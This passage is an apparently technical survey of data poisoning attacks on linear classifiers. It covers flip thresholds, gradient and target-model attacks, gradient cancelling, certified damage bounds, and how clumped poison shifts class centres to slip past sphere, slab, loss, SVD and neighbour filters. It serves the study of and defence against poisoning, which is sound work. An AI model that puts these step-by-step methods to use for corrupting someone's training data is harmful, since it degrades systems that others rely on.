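
For one feature, the exact corruption rate at which the predictions flip is easy to find. Put the clean points at yx = m and the poisoned points at yx = −R. At w = 0 every point has a hinge loss of 1 and pulls with full force, while the penalty has no slope at all. The clean data pull upwards with strength (1 − η)m and the poison pulls downwards with strength ηR. The two balance at

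η = m/(m + R).

For m = 0.5 and R = 1 this is 33%, as in Example A. For R = 9 it is 5.3%. The formula is simpler in terms of the budget: the flip happens at ε = m/R, which is 50% and 5.6% in these two cases. An attacker who can place points nine times as far away therefore needs only a ninth as many. With one poisoned point among 999 clean ones, the required distance is 499.5, which is why a point at 1,000 was more than enough. The formula doesn't include λ, so regularisation doesn't change the threshold.

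With many features, the clean data's pull at zero weights is the average of yx, which is a vector. To cancel it and leave the learner with no classifier, the attacker needs a budget of at least the length of this average divided by R. If some direction separates the clean points by a distance of at least m, the average is at least m long, and the attacker needs at least η = m/(m + R). This doesn't protect individual predictions, because tilting the boundary through one group of points can take much less poison than cancelling the whole pull. Under stronger assumptions about how the clean data are spread, *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization* (Talwar, 2020) proves that training on hinge loss with features in the unit ball keeps most clean predictions correct against a share of arbitrary outliers proportional to the margin. For small m and R = 1, m/(m + R) is also roughly proportional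 to m.

### Balls, boxes and word counts

The feasible set for real data is rarely a ball. Other feasible sets give the attacker different worst points, even for the same classifier. In the table, ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

| Feasible set | Highest hinge loss for fixed θ | Where the worst point lies |
|---|---|---|
| ‖x‖ ≤ R | 1 + R‖θ‖ | Directly against the weights |
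| Every feature between −1 and 1 | 1 + ‖θ‖₁ | At a corner, with each feature opposing its weight |
| Every feature between 0 and 1 | 1 + the larger of the total positive weight and the total negative weight (ignoring its sign) | At a corner, using only features whose weights have the same sign |
| Word counts 0, 1, 2, … | No limit | One word, repeated |

In many dimensions, the corners of a box with sides from −1 to 1 lie far outside a ball of radius 1. With 784 equal weights and ‖θ‖ = 1, the worst point in the ball has a hinge loss of 2. The worst point in the box has a loss of 29, because ‖θ‖₁ is 28. If a single feature has all the weight, ‖θ‖₁ equals ‖θ‖ and the worst loss is the same in both sets. The box therefore helps an attacker most when the classifier spreads its weight over many features.

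The toy spam filter from the first section shows the effect of word counts. Its only negative weights were −2 for "meeting" and −0.5 for the constant feature. If each feature only records whether a word occurs, the worst possible training message contains "meeting" alone and has the label spam. Its weighted sum is −2.5 and its hinge loss is 3.5. If the filter counts words instead, a message that repeats "meeting" 100 times has a loss of 201.5. The data format then sets no bound on the features, so the attacker can again use a single distant point.

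In three of the four two-class datasets in Koh and colleagues' experiments, feature values can be arbitrarily large. The Enron spam collection and the IMDB film reviews use word counts, which must be whole numbers but have no upper limit. Dogfish uses numbers computed by a neural network, which Koh and colleagues let take any value. For these three datasets, the limit has to come from the defender's filter. The fourth dataset, of handwritten digits, has a built-in range.

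Requiring whole numbers also makes the search harder. When each feature has its own range, the attacker can still set the features one at a time. A limit on distance makes those choices depend on each other, and Steinhardt and colleagues then had to solve an integer quadratic program, which was too large to solve even approximately for the film reviews. Like Koh and colleagues, they let the counts be fractions and rounded them at random, so that 0.3 became 1 three times in ten. This keeps each count right on average but increases the point's length. A message with 1,000 words at 0.01 each has length 0.32 before rounding and about 3.2 afterwards, when it contains about ten whole words. Rounding can easily move a point outside a ball it started in, so Koh and colleagues limited the expected squared distance after rounding.

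### Where the bound comes from in practice

Some data formats already have a bound, as pixel values do. In other cases the learner can impose one before training. Dividing each word-count vector by its length gives every message a vector of length 1, so R = 1, and repeating "meeting" can change the vector's direction but not its length. Clipping moves any value outside a chosen range to the nearest edge of that range. The attacker may still submit an enormous vector, but the learner trains only on the rescaled or clipped version.

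Choosing the range requires some trusted data. In one experiment, Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships using features from a neural network, and limited the attacker to the range between the smallest and largest clean value of each feature. They assumed the victim had a small number of clean samples. A tighter range isn't always better, because normalising and clipping also change the clean data. The flip threshold depends on the ratio m/R, so a transformation that halves both m and R leaves the threshold unchanged.

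All these bounds apply to feature vectors, and a vector within them may not correspond to any email or file that someone could send.

### The search for the best attack stays hard

With a bounded feasible set, finding the worst point for a fixed classifier is easy, and for a ball it takes one line of algebra. But the attacker wants the points that do the most damage after the learner has retrained on them, and these can be different. Take Example A with η = 40%, and move all the poison together to yx = −r:

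| Distance r | Weight after training | Clean hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1.25 |
| 9 | −0.11 | 1.06 |

Under the clean classifier, w = 2, a poisoned point has loss 1 + 2r, so the farthest point always looks best. But the damage after retraining peaks at r = 1 and then falls, because the learner can fit a more distant point with a smaller negative weight. Below r = 0.25 the damage is zero, so an attacker who starts there and tries small moves can't tell which direction would increase it.

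Such flat regions and false peaks are much harder to map when there are thousands of features and many separate points. Mei and Zhu described their version of the attacker's problem as convex, which would have ruled out false peaks, but Steinhardt and colleagues report that Mei and Zhu later said this was incorrect.

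## How are the poisoned points computed?

With one feature, an attacker can find the best place for the poison by trying a few distances and retraining each time, but with 784 features and hundreds of points there are too many combinations to try. The earliest attacks on linear classifiers repeatedly move the poisoned points in the direction that increases the damage fastest. Later ones pick a classifier first and then look for data that would produce it, and some ignore the learner and use a rule of thumb. None of these methods can rule out a stronger attack, and the one attempt described below to do so for logistic regression has not yet succeeded.

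### Following the slope

Biggio and colleagues move a single poisoned point in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the hinge loss on the attacker's validation sample. This loss depends on the point only through the trained classifier, so they need to know how the classifier changes when the point moves.

Example A shows the calculation for one feature. Suppose η = 40% and all the poison is at yx = −r, with r between 0.25 and 1. Every point is then inside the margin and contributes its full gradient, so the learned weight is w = 3 − 4r. If the poison moves outwards by 0.01, w falls by 0.04 and the clean hinge loss, 1 − 0.5w, rises by 0.02.

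With many features, the trained weights are a weighted sum of the training points, θ = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where each αᵢ lies between 0 and the constant C from the first section. A correctly classified point outside the margin has α = 0, and a point inside the margin has α = C. Only points on the edge of the margin, where y⟨θ, x⟩ = 1, can have values in between. When the poisoned point moves slightly, the edge points must stay on the edge for the solution to remain optimal. This gives one linear equation per edge point, plus one for the constant term. Solving them gives the change in every α, and therefore in the validation loss.

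The whole attack has four steps.

1. Copy a training point from one class and give it the other class's label.
2. Retrain with this point included, starting from the previous solution to save time.
3. Compute the slope of the validation loss and move the point a small, fixed distance in that direction.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops rising or the point gets too far from the training data.

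The steps have to be small because the equations hold only while the same points stay on the edge of the margin. In Example A, w = 3 − 4r holds only until r = 1, where the poisoned points reach that edge. Beyond it, w = −1/r, so moving the points farther out reduces the damage. The slope is also proportional to the poisoned point's own α. If the point moves to where the classifier already fits it well, its α drops to zero, and the slope no longer gives the search a direction.

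Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on three pairs of handwritten digits (7 and 1, 9 and 8, 4 and 0), with 100 training images per pair. In the runs they show, one poisoned image raised the error rate on test images from 2–5% to 15–20%. The copied image had the wrong label from the start, but the search did much more damage than the mislabelling alone. It made the image look more like the digit named by its false label. For example, the bottom of a 7 labelled as a 1 straightened until it resembled a 1. When they added several points one after another, the error rate averaged over repeated random samples grew steadily with the number of points, although results varied a lot between samples.

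### Moving the whole training set

Mei and Zhu extended this calculation to other learners and to many points at once. They treat poisoning as a kind of machine teaching, the problem that Liu and Zhu studied, with the attacker as a teacher who has a bad lesson in mind. Their method needs a learner whose solution satisfies a set of equations f(D, θ) = 0, where D is the training data. For a smooth convex objective, these equations just set its gradient to zero. If D changes slightly, θ must change so that the equations still hold, which gives

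∂θ/∂D = −(∂f/∂θ)⁻¹ (∂f/∂D).

To find how changing the training data affects their objective, the attacker multiplies the derivative of the learned weights with respect to the data by the gradient of the objective with respect to the weights. They then move the data a step along the resulting gradient, retrain the model and repeat. Mei and Zhu derived the formula for the derivative of the weights for support vector machines, logistic regression and linear regression.

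Their attacker alters existing points, and the objective penalises larger changes. In the wine demonstration, the attack reached its target weights with an effort of 370, measured as half the sum of squared changes, scaled by a constant. A simpler attack, which moved every wine to the nearest position where the target weights gave it zero hinge loss, required an effort of 515. In the spam demonstration, where the attacker wanted the filter to ignore the word "credit", the attack took an effort of 232, compared with 390 for setting that feature to zero in every message.

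How the attacker measures effort can change the attack. Mei and Zhu's third example uses the number of days per year that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen between 1900 and 2000, which fell by about 0.1 days a year. An attacker wants to hide this warming trend by altering the records. The attack that takes the least effort spreads small changes over the century if effort is the sum of squared changes, but alters a single year if effort is the sum of absolute changes.

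The method needs quantities that vary continuously, so it can't choose which labels to flip or handle integer word counts directly. It also stops at the first local maximum it reaches, and Suya and colleagues report that attacks of this type often get stuck at poor ones.

### Choosing the classifier first

Suya and colleagues first choose a target model, θₚ, and then find points that lead the learner to it. The choice of T affects only the first step, so the same search for points works whether the attack targets a whole population or a small group.

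The attacker first chooses θₚ using a heuristic from Koh and colleagues, which trains a classifier on data with many wrong labels. The attacker then builds the poisoned set one point at a time.

1. Train on the clean data and all the poison so far, which gives a classifier θₜ.
2. Among all allowed points, find the one where the loss under θₜ exceeds the loss under θₚ by the most.
3. Add that point to the training set and return to step 1.
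4. Stop when the largest difference in step 2 is small enough.

Each new point has a higher loss under the current classifier than under the target, so adding it moves the learner towards the target. For hinge loss and a convex feasible set, a standard solver can find the maximum in step 2 for each label. Wherever the current classifier θₜ has a positive loss, the difference between the two losses is a linear function minus a convex one, so it is concave and has no local maxima below the global one.

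In Example A, suppose the target is w = −1 and the poison can be at most 1 from zero. At the start, w = 2, and the current loss exceeds the target's loss by the most at yx = −1, where the losses are 3 and 0 respectively. The algorithm adds points there one at a time. With 1,000 clean points, the first 250 poisoned points don't move the weight, so an attacker following the slope of the damage would have no reason to continue. Suya and colleagues' algorithm continues because the difference in loss is still 3. The weight reaches −1 after 667 points.

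They prove that the algorithm gets as close as the attacker likes to any target that some training set could produce. The proof treats training as a repeated game in which the learner always picks the classifier with the lowest total loss so far. Such a player's regret, the extra loss compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight, grows only like log T over T rounds. Let F be the learner's objective on n clean points and θ꜀ the clean classifier. After T poisoned points, at least one classifier along the way has a largest loss difference from the target of at most a constant times

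(log T + n[F(θₚ) − F(θ꜀)]) / T.

For a fixed clean dataset, this shrinks roughly like (log T)/T. The paper's abstract gives a slower rate, one over the square root of the number of poisoned points, for the distance between the classifiers. The second term in the bracket usually matters more in practice. It grows with the amount of clean data and with how badly the target fits that data, so a target that fits the clean data fairly well needs fewer poisoned points.

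### How many points a target needs

Suya and colleagues' minimum numbers of points, quoted in the second section, come from comparing the target with rival classifiers. Take any rival θ that fits the clean data better than the target does. The poison has to make up the difference, and each poisoned point can contribute only so much. Let D be the largest amount by which the loss under θ exceeds the loss under θₚ at any allowed point. Then

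number of poisoned points ≥ n[F(θₚ) − F(θ)] / [D + (λ/2)(‖θ‖² − ‖θₚ‖²)].

Every rival gives a valid minimum, so the attacker can try many and keep the highest. For the target w = −1 in Example A, with 1,000 clean points, some rivals give the following minimums.

| Rival weight | Minimum number of poisoned points |
|---|---|
| 2 (the clean classifier) | 429 |
| 1 | 500 |
| 0 | 579 |
| −0.9 | 658 |

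As the rival approaches the target, the minimum rises towards 667, the number that the attack uses. Suya and colleagues don't have to train rivals separately, because their algorithm already trains a new classifier after every added point. They can't compute the minimum for logistic regression, which replaces the hinge loss with the smooth loss log(1 + exp(−y⟨θ, x⟩)), because step 2 then has local maxima that aren't the global maximum and D is only approximate.

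The attack still works well on logistic regression. For one group of low earners in the census data, 1,630 poisoned points cut accuracy from 100% to 0.5%, while the attack of Koh and colleagues left it at 95.8%. Suya and colleagues attribute the difference to the objective of Koh and colleagues' attack, which becomes much harder to optimise when the loss isn't the hinge loss.

These attacks can require many poisoned points. The attack that reduced accuracy on 1s and 7s to 90.2% used 5,458, a budget of 42% of the 13,007 clean images. Biggio and colleagues did more damage with a budget of 1%, but their classifier was trained on 100 images. Because there were fewer images than pixels, the clean data probably left the classifier almost unconstrained in many directions, and an attacker can exploit this with a single point.

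Retraining takes most of the algorithm's running time. Adding two copies of each poisoned point roughly halved the running time on the 1s and 7s, and reduced the attack's success by at most 0.7%. The quality of the target θₚ is a bigger problem, because the guarantees only cover reaching it. The attack will converge on θₚ even if it is a poor choice.

### Gradient cancelling

The minimum budget quoted in the last section from Lu and colleagues, for reaching given weights w when the features are unbounded, comes from the requirement that the gradients at w cancel out. Without a penalty, the average clean gradient plus ε times the average poisoned gradient must be zero, so the same sum must be zero when each gradient is replaced by its inner product with w. In that sum, a poisoned point inside the margin contributes −y⟨w, x⟩, which is at least −1 because y⟨w, x⟩ is at most 1 there. A point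 beyond the margin contributes nothing. The poison can therefore offset at most ε, so ε must be at least the clean data's contribution, G.

With a penalty, the poisoned points must also offset λ‖w‖². For w = −1 in Example A, this gives η ≥ 0.5(1 − η) + 0.1, so η must be at least 40%, which is exactly right. With logistic loss, each poisoned point can contribute no less than about −0.28, so Lu and colleagues' threshold is about 3.6 times the clean contribution.

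Their attack, gradient cancelling, uses the same condition to find the points.

1. Compute the average clean gradient at the target weights, once.
2. Start with a random sample of clean points as the poison.
3. Add ε times the poison's average gradient to the clean one, and measure the length of the sum.
4. Move every poisoned point in the direction that shortens the sum, push it back into the feasible set if necessary, and return to step 3.

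The target weights never change, so the attacker doesn't need to retrain during the search. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the attacker changes only the poisoned points' features and keeps their original labels. The attack generalises an earlier one by Koh and colleagues to other losses and to neural networks.

None of Lu and colleagues' experiments uses hinge loss. The closest is logistic regression on all ten handwritten digits, where the clean classifier's accuracy was 92.4%. They made a target by directly altering the trained weights, which lowered accuracy by 70.9 percentage points. According to their threshold, reproducing those weights by poisoning requires a budget of 115%, which means more poison than clean data. The table shows how far accuracy fell with smaller budgets, in percentage points.

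| Budget ε | Features unlimited | Features clipped to the clean data's range |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 22.8 | 11.3 |
| 10% | 63.8 | 26.8 |
| 100% | 67.0 | 29.0 |

With a budget of 10%, less than a tenth of the threshold, the attack caused most of the damage. The threshold applies to one exact set of weights, and a classifier whose weights are far from these can still be very bad, so a defender shouldn't treat the threshold as a safe level of poisoning. The right-hand column shows how much of the damage depended on values that real images can't have. Lu and colleagues clipped the points to the allowed range only after the search had finished, so a search that kept them within those limits throughout might do more damage.

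*Exploring the Limits of Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, shows how much the target's scale matters. Halving all the target weights leaves the target's predictions unchanged but reduces the threshold from 115% to 54%. With a 3% budget, it increased the drop in accuracy from 23 to 44 points. The earlier version also compares gradient cancelling with Suya and colleagues' attack on images of 1s and 7s, using logistic regression and the same targets. With 2,113 poisoned images, the two attacks reduced accuracy by almost the same amount, 8.8 and 8.7 points. Gradient cancelling is faster, especially for neural networks, where Suya and colleagues' method usually took weeks.

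### Rules of thumb

The simplest attack adds mislabelled copies of clean points, much as Jagielski and colleagues did with groups. It needs no optimisation or knowledge of the learner, but it can only place poison where there is already data. In Example A, a mislabelled copy has yx = −0.5. With η = 40%, these copies raise the clean hinge loss to 0.5 and cause no errors, whereas poison at yx = −1 raises it to 1.5 and makes every prediction wrong.

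In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Vascon and colleagues (2021) ask whether the two-level problem is worth solving when the victim is linear. Their attack, Beta Poisoning, looks for points that are as typical as possible of one class and labels them as the other. It estimates the density of that class across the feature space and moves each poisoned point to where the density is high. Each poisoned point is a weighted mixture of a few real samples, and the attacker adjusts only the mixing weights, called β, which are far fewer than the features. The search never trains a classifier. Cinà and colleagues found that it did at least as much damage as attacks that solve the two-level problem, in much less time.

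That result partly reflects how often the slower attacks get stuck. Beta Poisoning doesn't use the attacker's real objective, so it can miss positions that would do more harm. In Example A, each class is densest at its clean points, so the method would produce the same mislabelled copies as before and miss the better position at −1.

### Why the fewest label flips are hard to find

An attacker who can only flip labels must choose which ones to flip, and n labels allow 2ⁿ combinations. Gupta and colleagues proved that finding the fewest flips that allow one chosen prediction to change is NP-complete.

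The attacker can quickly check a proposed set of label flips by using linear programming to test whether some linear classifier fits all the labels after the flips and gives the desired answer on the target point. Finding the smallest set that works is hard because it includes the NP-hard problem of finding the linear classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on a training set.

Any instance of the older problem can be turned into an attack by adding a feature that is zero for every training point and a target point for which only that feature is nonzero. The new feature's weight can give the target any prediction without affecting the training points, so the attacker only has to find a classifier that disagrees with as few training labels as possible and then flip those labels. A fast method for the attack would therefore also solve the older problem.

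This hardness result applies to the worst case and doesn't make attacks on ordinary data difficult. An attacker rarely needs the smallest possible set. It is more of a problem for a defender who wants to know that no smaller set would work.

### Trying to prove that an attack is the best

In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) tried to find the most damaging choice of features for the poisoned points and prove that no other choice does more damage. Their learner uses logistic loss with a penalty, and every feature lies between 0 and 1. The attacker adds a fixed number of points whose labels alternate between the two classes, and chooses their features to maximise the loss on the clean training data.

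Moreira Costa and colleagues start by replacing the learner's problem with the equation that sets its gradient to zero. This leaves a single problem, but some of its terms are hard to handle. Each training point contributes to the weights with a strength α between 0 and 1, an S-shaped function of the point's weighted sum. For poisoned points, α also multiplies the unknown features. They remove most of these difficulties in three steps.

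1. They treat each α as a separate unknown. A standard inequality from convex analysis gives every point a "gap" that is never negative, and is zero only when α has the correct value. Requiring the sum of all the gaps to be at most zero forces every α to be correct, and this single requirement is convex.
2. They replace the features x of each poisoned point with h = αx, so that the gradient equation becomes linear. Afterwards, dividing h by α recovers the features.
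3. They use the same relations to rewrite the clean loss, which the attacker wants to maximise, as a concave function. A concave function has no false peaks.

The problem would be convex without the equations that require each poisoned point's α, weighted sum and h to be consistent with each other. These equations contain products of two unknowns, such as a weight times an entry of h.

The solver SCIP handles the products by branch and bound. It replaces each product with linear limits that are valid over the current ranges of the two unknowns, which gives an upper bound on the damage. It then splits the ranges into smaller pieces, where the limits are tighter, and repeats. If the upper bound falls to the damage done by the best attack found so far, that attack is provably optimal.

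Moreira Costa and colleagues used eight datasets, including breast-cancer biopsies, banknotes and spam, with budgets of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. They first ran an ordinary local solver from five random starting points. It usually finished in under a second, but took between 8 and 68 seconds on average on the spam data. With a 5% budget, accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points on the biopsies, 13 on the banknotes and 26 on the spam. With a 20% budget, the drop on the banknotes reached 29 points. On the spam data, raising the budget from 5% to 20% increased the total clean loss, which the attacker maximises, from 908 to 998, but the drop in accuracy stayed at about 26 or 27 points.

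SCIP then ran with a one-hour limit for each combination of dataset and budget, using four versions of the problem. None of the 128 runs proved that an attack was optimal. For the biopsies with a 5% budget, the best attack found had a total clean loss of 45.6. Comparing the learner with one that has zero weights, much as in the last section, shows that no attack can exceed 149. The new formulation reduced this limit to 73.8, so the best possible attack could still be up to 62% stronger than the one found. Across all the datasets and budgets, the remaining gap was between 4% and 78%. The smallest gap was on stock-market data, where the zero-weights comparison alone gave almost as good a limit. The clean classifier there was right only 51% of the time, so an attack could do little damage.

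The upper bounds stay loose because the solver has little information about the poisoned points. Moreira Costa and colleagues tightened the ranges of the unknowns before starting SCIP. For the clean points' weighted sums, the new ranges were 5% to 38% as wide as the old ones. For the poisoned points, whose features can be anywhere in the box, the ranges of the weighted sums didn't change in 24 of 32 cases, and α could still be almost anything between 0 and 1. These unknowns appear in the products, so the linear limits remain poor until the solver has split the ranges many times. There are also many products, about 16,000 in the spam data with a 20% budget, where 276 poisoned points have 58 features each.

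Moreira Costa and colleagues did not treat hinge loss, though they suggest that the approach may extend to other convex losses. Hinge loss would simplify part of the approach, because the gap of a point with weighted sum s = ⟨θ, x⟩ would be max(0, 1 − ys) − α(1 − ys), which contains no logarithms or exponentials. The clean loss would still have a concave form, and the gradient equation would still be linear in h.

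Recovering the poisoned points would be harder with hinge loss than with logistic loss. With logistic loss, every point affects the weights at least slightly, so α is never zero and the attacker can always divide by it. With hinge loss, a poisoned point beyond the margin has α = 0 and h = 0, so the attacker can't recover its features from these values. The formulation would also need an extra condition to ensure that some allowed point lies beyond the margin. Otherwise, the solver could remove a poisoned point's influence by setting α and h to zero even when no such point exists. The products of unknowns would remain, so changing the loss wouldn't remove the main obstacle to a proof.

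## How much harm can any attacker do to a learner that filters its data?

Steinhardt and colleagues looked for a limit on the damage that any attack within a given budget can do, rather than testing attacks one by one. Their learner discards outliers and then minimises hinge loss on the remaining data. They compute an upper bound on the worst possible damage, which the branch-and-bound search in the last section could not compute exactly. The bound is much easier to compute, and the same calculation also produces an attack.

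### The sphere and the slab

The defender averages the feature vectors in each class to find the class centres, μ₊ and μ₋. Two filters then compare each training point with the centre of the class given by its label.

- The sphere filter keeps a point if ‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y, so it discards anything too far from the centre in any direction.
- The slab filter keeps a point if |⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ₋y⟩| ≤ s_y, where μ₋y is the other class's centre. It only looks at how far the point lies from its own centre along the line between the two centres.

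In high dimensions the sphere has to be wide. If each of 784 features has a standard deviation of 0.1, a typical clean point is 2.8 away from its centre, although none of its features is unusual. A sphere that keeps such points may also keep a poisoned "1" that lies among the 7s or beyond them. The slab blocks that poisoned point because it measures distance only along the direction that separates the classes. On its own, however, the slab would not limit how far the attacker could place a point in the other directions.

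The defender chooses the thresholds r and s, for example to remove 30% of the data. Steinhardt and colleagues begin with an "oracle" filter that uses the true class centres. No real defender knows these centres, but a realistic version of the filter is unlikely to stop attacks that get past the oracle.

### From test loss to minimax loss

The attacker wants a high hinge loss on new data from the clean distribution. Steinhardt and colleagues replace this goal in three steps.

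1. They replace the test loss with the average hinge loss on the clean training data. This is an approximation, and it fails if the classifier overfits.
2. They add the poisoned points' losses. Hinge loss is never negative, so the total can only go up.
3. They assume that the filter removes no clean points. This is also an approximation, and it is reasonable if the discarded clean points had little influence on the classifier.

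The result is the clean loss plus ε times the average loss on the poison, which is exactly what the learner minimises (apart from any penalty on the weights). The attacker's problem becomes

M = max over allowed poison, min over θ, of [clean loss(θ) + ε × average poison loss(θ)].

M is the minimax loss, the highest training loss an attacker can force on a learner that fits the clean and poisoned data as well as it can. The attacker maximises this loss and the learner minimises it, whereas in the original two-level problem they optimised different quantities.

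The accuracy of the first approximation depends on the amount of data. Steinhardt and colleagues limit the length of the weights to ρ and cite a standard result for features of length at most R. With probability 1 − δ, the clean training loss and the test loss differ by at most ρR(√(4/n) + √(log(1/δ)/2n)) for every allowed classifier, including any that an attacker could produce. At 95% confidence, this bound is 0.028ρR for the 13,007 images of handwritten 1s and 7s (MNIST-1-7) and 0.076ρR for the 1,800 Dogfish images. A classifier can give a point zero hinge loss only if ρR is at least 1, and the Dogfish bound is then at least 0.076. The difference between the two losses matters in practice, because Suya and colleagues later found that attacks designed using the Dogfish test images caused far more errors on those images than on the clean training images.

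### Swapping the minimum and the maximum

In M, the attacker chooses the poison first and the learner responds. If the learner had to commit to θ first, the attacker could only do better, so reversing the order gives an upper bound on M. It also makes the attacker's choice easy. Against a fixed θ, the best attack puts every poisoned point at the allowed point with the highest loss. Therefore

M ≤ min over θ of U(θ), where U(θ) = clean loss(θ) + ε × (highest loss of any allowed point under θ).

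Any θ gives a valid upper bound, though some give tighter bounds than others. U is convex even if the feasible set is non-convex or consists of separate points, because the maximum of convex functions is convex.

The algorithm looks for a good θ and collects poison along the way.

1. Start with all weights at zero.
2. Find the allowed point with the highest hinge loss under the current weights and add it to the attack.
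3. Compute U at the current weights, and keep the lowest value so far.
4. Move the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the clean loss plus ε times the loss at the new point. If they become longer than ρ, scale them back.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has εn points.

The lowest U is an upper bound on M. Training a classifier on the clean data plus the collected points gives a lower bound, because those points are one possible attack.

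The gap between the upper and lower bounds is at most the algorithm's average regret, as defined in the last section. In each round, the algorithm's loss is U at its current weights, so its average loss is at least the lowest U. The best fixed choice in hindsight is the classifier trained on the clean data and all the collected poison. For suitable step sizes, the average regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(εn), so the two bounds approach each other.

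### The bound for a ball

If the filter only requires ‖x‖ ≤ R, the highest loss for a given θ is 1 + R‖θ‖, as the third section showed. The bound is then

min over θ of [clean loss(θ) + ε(1 + R‖θ‖)].

Calculating the upper bound on the harm an attacker can do is an ordinary training problem on the clean data, with an added penalty for weight vectors with a large norm. The bound is low if a classifier with a small-norm weight vector fits the clean data well.

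Suppose there is one feature, with clean points at yx = 0.5, R = 1 and no penalty in the learner's objective. For weights w between 0 and 2, the expression is 1 − 0.5w + ε(1 + w). This is a straight line, so its minimum is at one end, and the bound is the smaller of 1 + ε (at w = 0) and 3ε (at w = 2).

| Budget ε | Bound | Highest clean hinge loss an attacker can cause |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.09 | 0 |
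| 30% | 0.9 | 0 |
| 67% | 1.67 | just under 1.67 |

Below ε = 50%, no attack does any damage. The poison can't outweigh the clean data, so the learner doesn't fit it, and the bound consists entirely of the loss on the poison, which is up to 3 per point. Above 50%, the bound is exact. Poison placed just beyond yx = −0.5/ε makes the learner switch to fitting the poison perfectly, and all the loss is then on the clean data. The second step of the chain is accurate only when the learner fits the poison.

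With clean points at distance m, the two candidates are ε(1 + R/m) and 1 + ε. They are equal at ε = m/R, which is also the budget at which the predictions flip. In this example that budget is 50%, but the bound reaches 1 at ε = 33%, and from there it no longer limits the error rate.

### Results with true and estimated centres

The table gives test error rates before and after the attack for linear classifiers trained with hinge loss, with both filters applied to the training data. The last column gives an approximate limit that holds for any attack.

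| Dataset | Centres | Budget ε | Before | After | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | True | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 7% |
| Dogfish | True | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 10% |
| IMDB film reviews | True | 3% | 12% | 23% | none of use |
| MNIST-1-7 | Estimated from poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 40% | none of use |
| Dogfish | Estimated from poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 22% | none of use |

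For the images with true centres, the 4% is the worst result among the attacks that Steinhardt and colleagues tried. They also tried following the slope of the test loss, which seemed to get stuck in local maxima, and adding mislabelled copies of clean points, which was too weak. Their own attack reached its upper bound on the training loss, and the classifier fitted the poison almost perfectly except at small budgets. Most of the poison for MNIST-1-7 sat close to a single point on the edge of the feasible set, although the attacker could have spread it out.

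The film reviews and the Enron emails were much easier to attack. The upper bounds for both were far above the damage the attacks achieved, partly because the bounds allow fractional word counts while the attacks must use whole words. The bounds therefore guarantee little, but the attack on the film reviews is convincing without them, because it nearly doubled the error rate with a 3% budget against a filter better than any real one.

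### How poison turns the slab

A practical defender has to estimate the class centres from data that already contain the poison, so the attacker can use the poison to shift those estimates. For example, suppose two clean classes of equal size have centres at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the slab filter keeps points within 1 of their own class's centre, measured along the line joining the two centres. The attacker labels all the poison as the left-hand class. If the filter uses the true centres, it removes any poison to the right of 0.

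With ε = 30%, poison makes up 37.5% of the left-hand class. The attacker puts all of it at (3, 2.31), far beyond the right-hand class. This pulls the left-hand class's estimated centre to (0.5, 0.87), so the line between the two estimated centres runs diagonally. The direction from the left-hand class's new centre to the poison is perpendicular to that line, so the slab filter measures the poison's distance along the line as zero. A sphere filter of radius 3 would also keep the poison, because it is only 2.9 from the estimated centre.

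The same trick is much harder with a small budget. At ε = 3%, poison makes up only 5.7% of its class and barely moves the centre. To get a slab distance of zero with a first coordinate of 3, the poison would have to be about 11 from its class's estimated centre, so the sphere filter would remove it. Real data behave similarly. With estimated centres and ε up to 5%, the highest training loss Steinhardt and colleagues found on MNIST-1-7 was 0.12.

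Exposing the filter's weakness takes a purpose-built attack. Steinhardt and colleagues showed that an attacker needs at most four distinct points, two in each class. In each pair, one point is inside the margin and pulls on the weights, while the other can be beyond the margin, where it moves the class centre without affecting the weights. For a given split of the poison among the four points, a standard type of convex program finds their best positions, and the attacker tries many random splits. On MNIST-1-7 with ε = 30%, this raised the error rate by 39 percentage points. A gradient attack by Koh and colleagues raised it by 7.5 points when it kept updating the centres. When the attack treated the centres as fixed, the increase was only 1.1 points, so a defender who tested only that version would have thought the filter was safe.

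### Five filters and three attacks

Koh and colleagues published this gradient attack in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2022. They kept to budgets of 3% or less and tried to beat more kinds of filter, each of which removes the most suspicious 5% of each class.

| Filter | What it discards | How the attack passes |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | Points far from their class's centre | The search only allows points inside the sphere |
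| Slab | Points far from that centre along the line between centres | The search only allows points inside the slab |
| Loss | Points that a classifier trained on all the data fits badly | Many copies of one point give the learner a reason to fit it |
| SVD | Points outside the main directions in which the data vary | A large enough clump becomes part of one of those directions |
| Nearest neighbours | Points far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | Copies are each other's neighbours |

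The last three filters treat a point as suspicious if it is isolated, so the attacker puts the poison in a few tight clumps. Koh and colleagues proved that this doesn't weaken the attack. If the feasible set is fixed and convex for each class, any classifier that an attacker can produce with some number of poisoned points is also reachable with at most that number placed at two distinct locations, one per class. (The proof allows fractional copies.)

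With the hinge loss, each point inside the margin with label +1 adds −x to the gradient, so only the sum of these points matters. The attacker can replace them with the same number of copies of their average, which is also inside the margin and, because the set of allowed points is convex, also allowed. Points beyond the margin add nothing to the gradient, and a learner with a fixed C would return the same weights without them. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can avoid this by adding a little random noise to each copy.

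Koh and colleagues built three attacks on this result.

- The influence attack follows the slope of the test loss, as Biggio and colleagues did, but moves only two points and pushes them back into the feasible set after every step. It also smooths the hinge loss, whose slope is otherwise a poor guide.
- The KKT attack, which takes its name from the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions for a minimum, first picks a target model. The attacker gets candidates by flipping the labels of test points that the clean classifier already fits badly, adding several copies of them to the clean data and training on the result. For each candidate, the attack then solves the gradient-cancelling problem from the last section for just two points.
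- The min-max attack is the algorithm of Steinhardt and colleagues with one more rule: every poisoned point must have a low loss under the target model.

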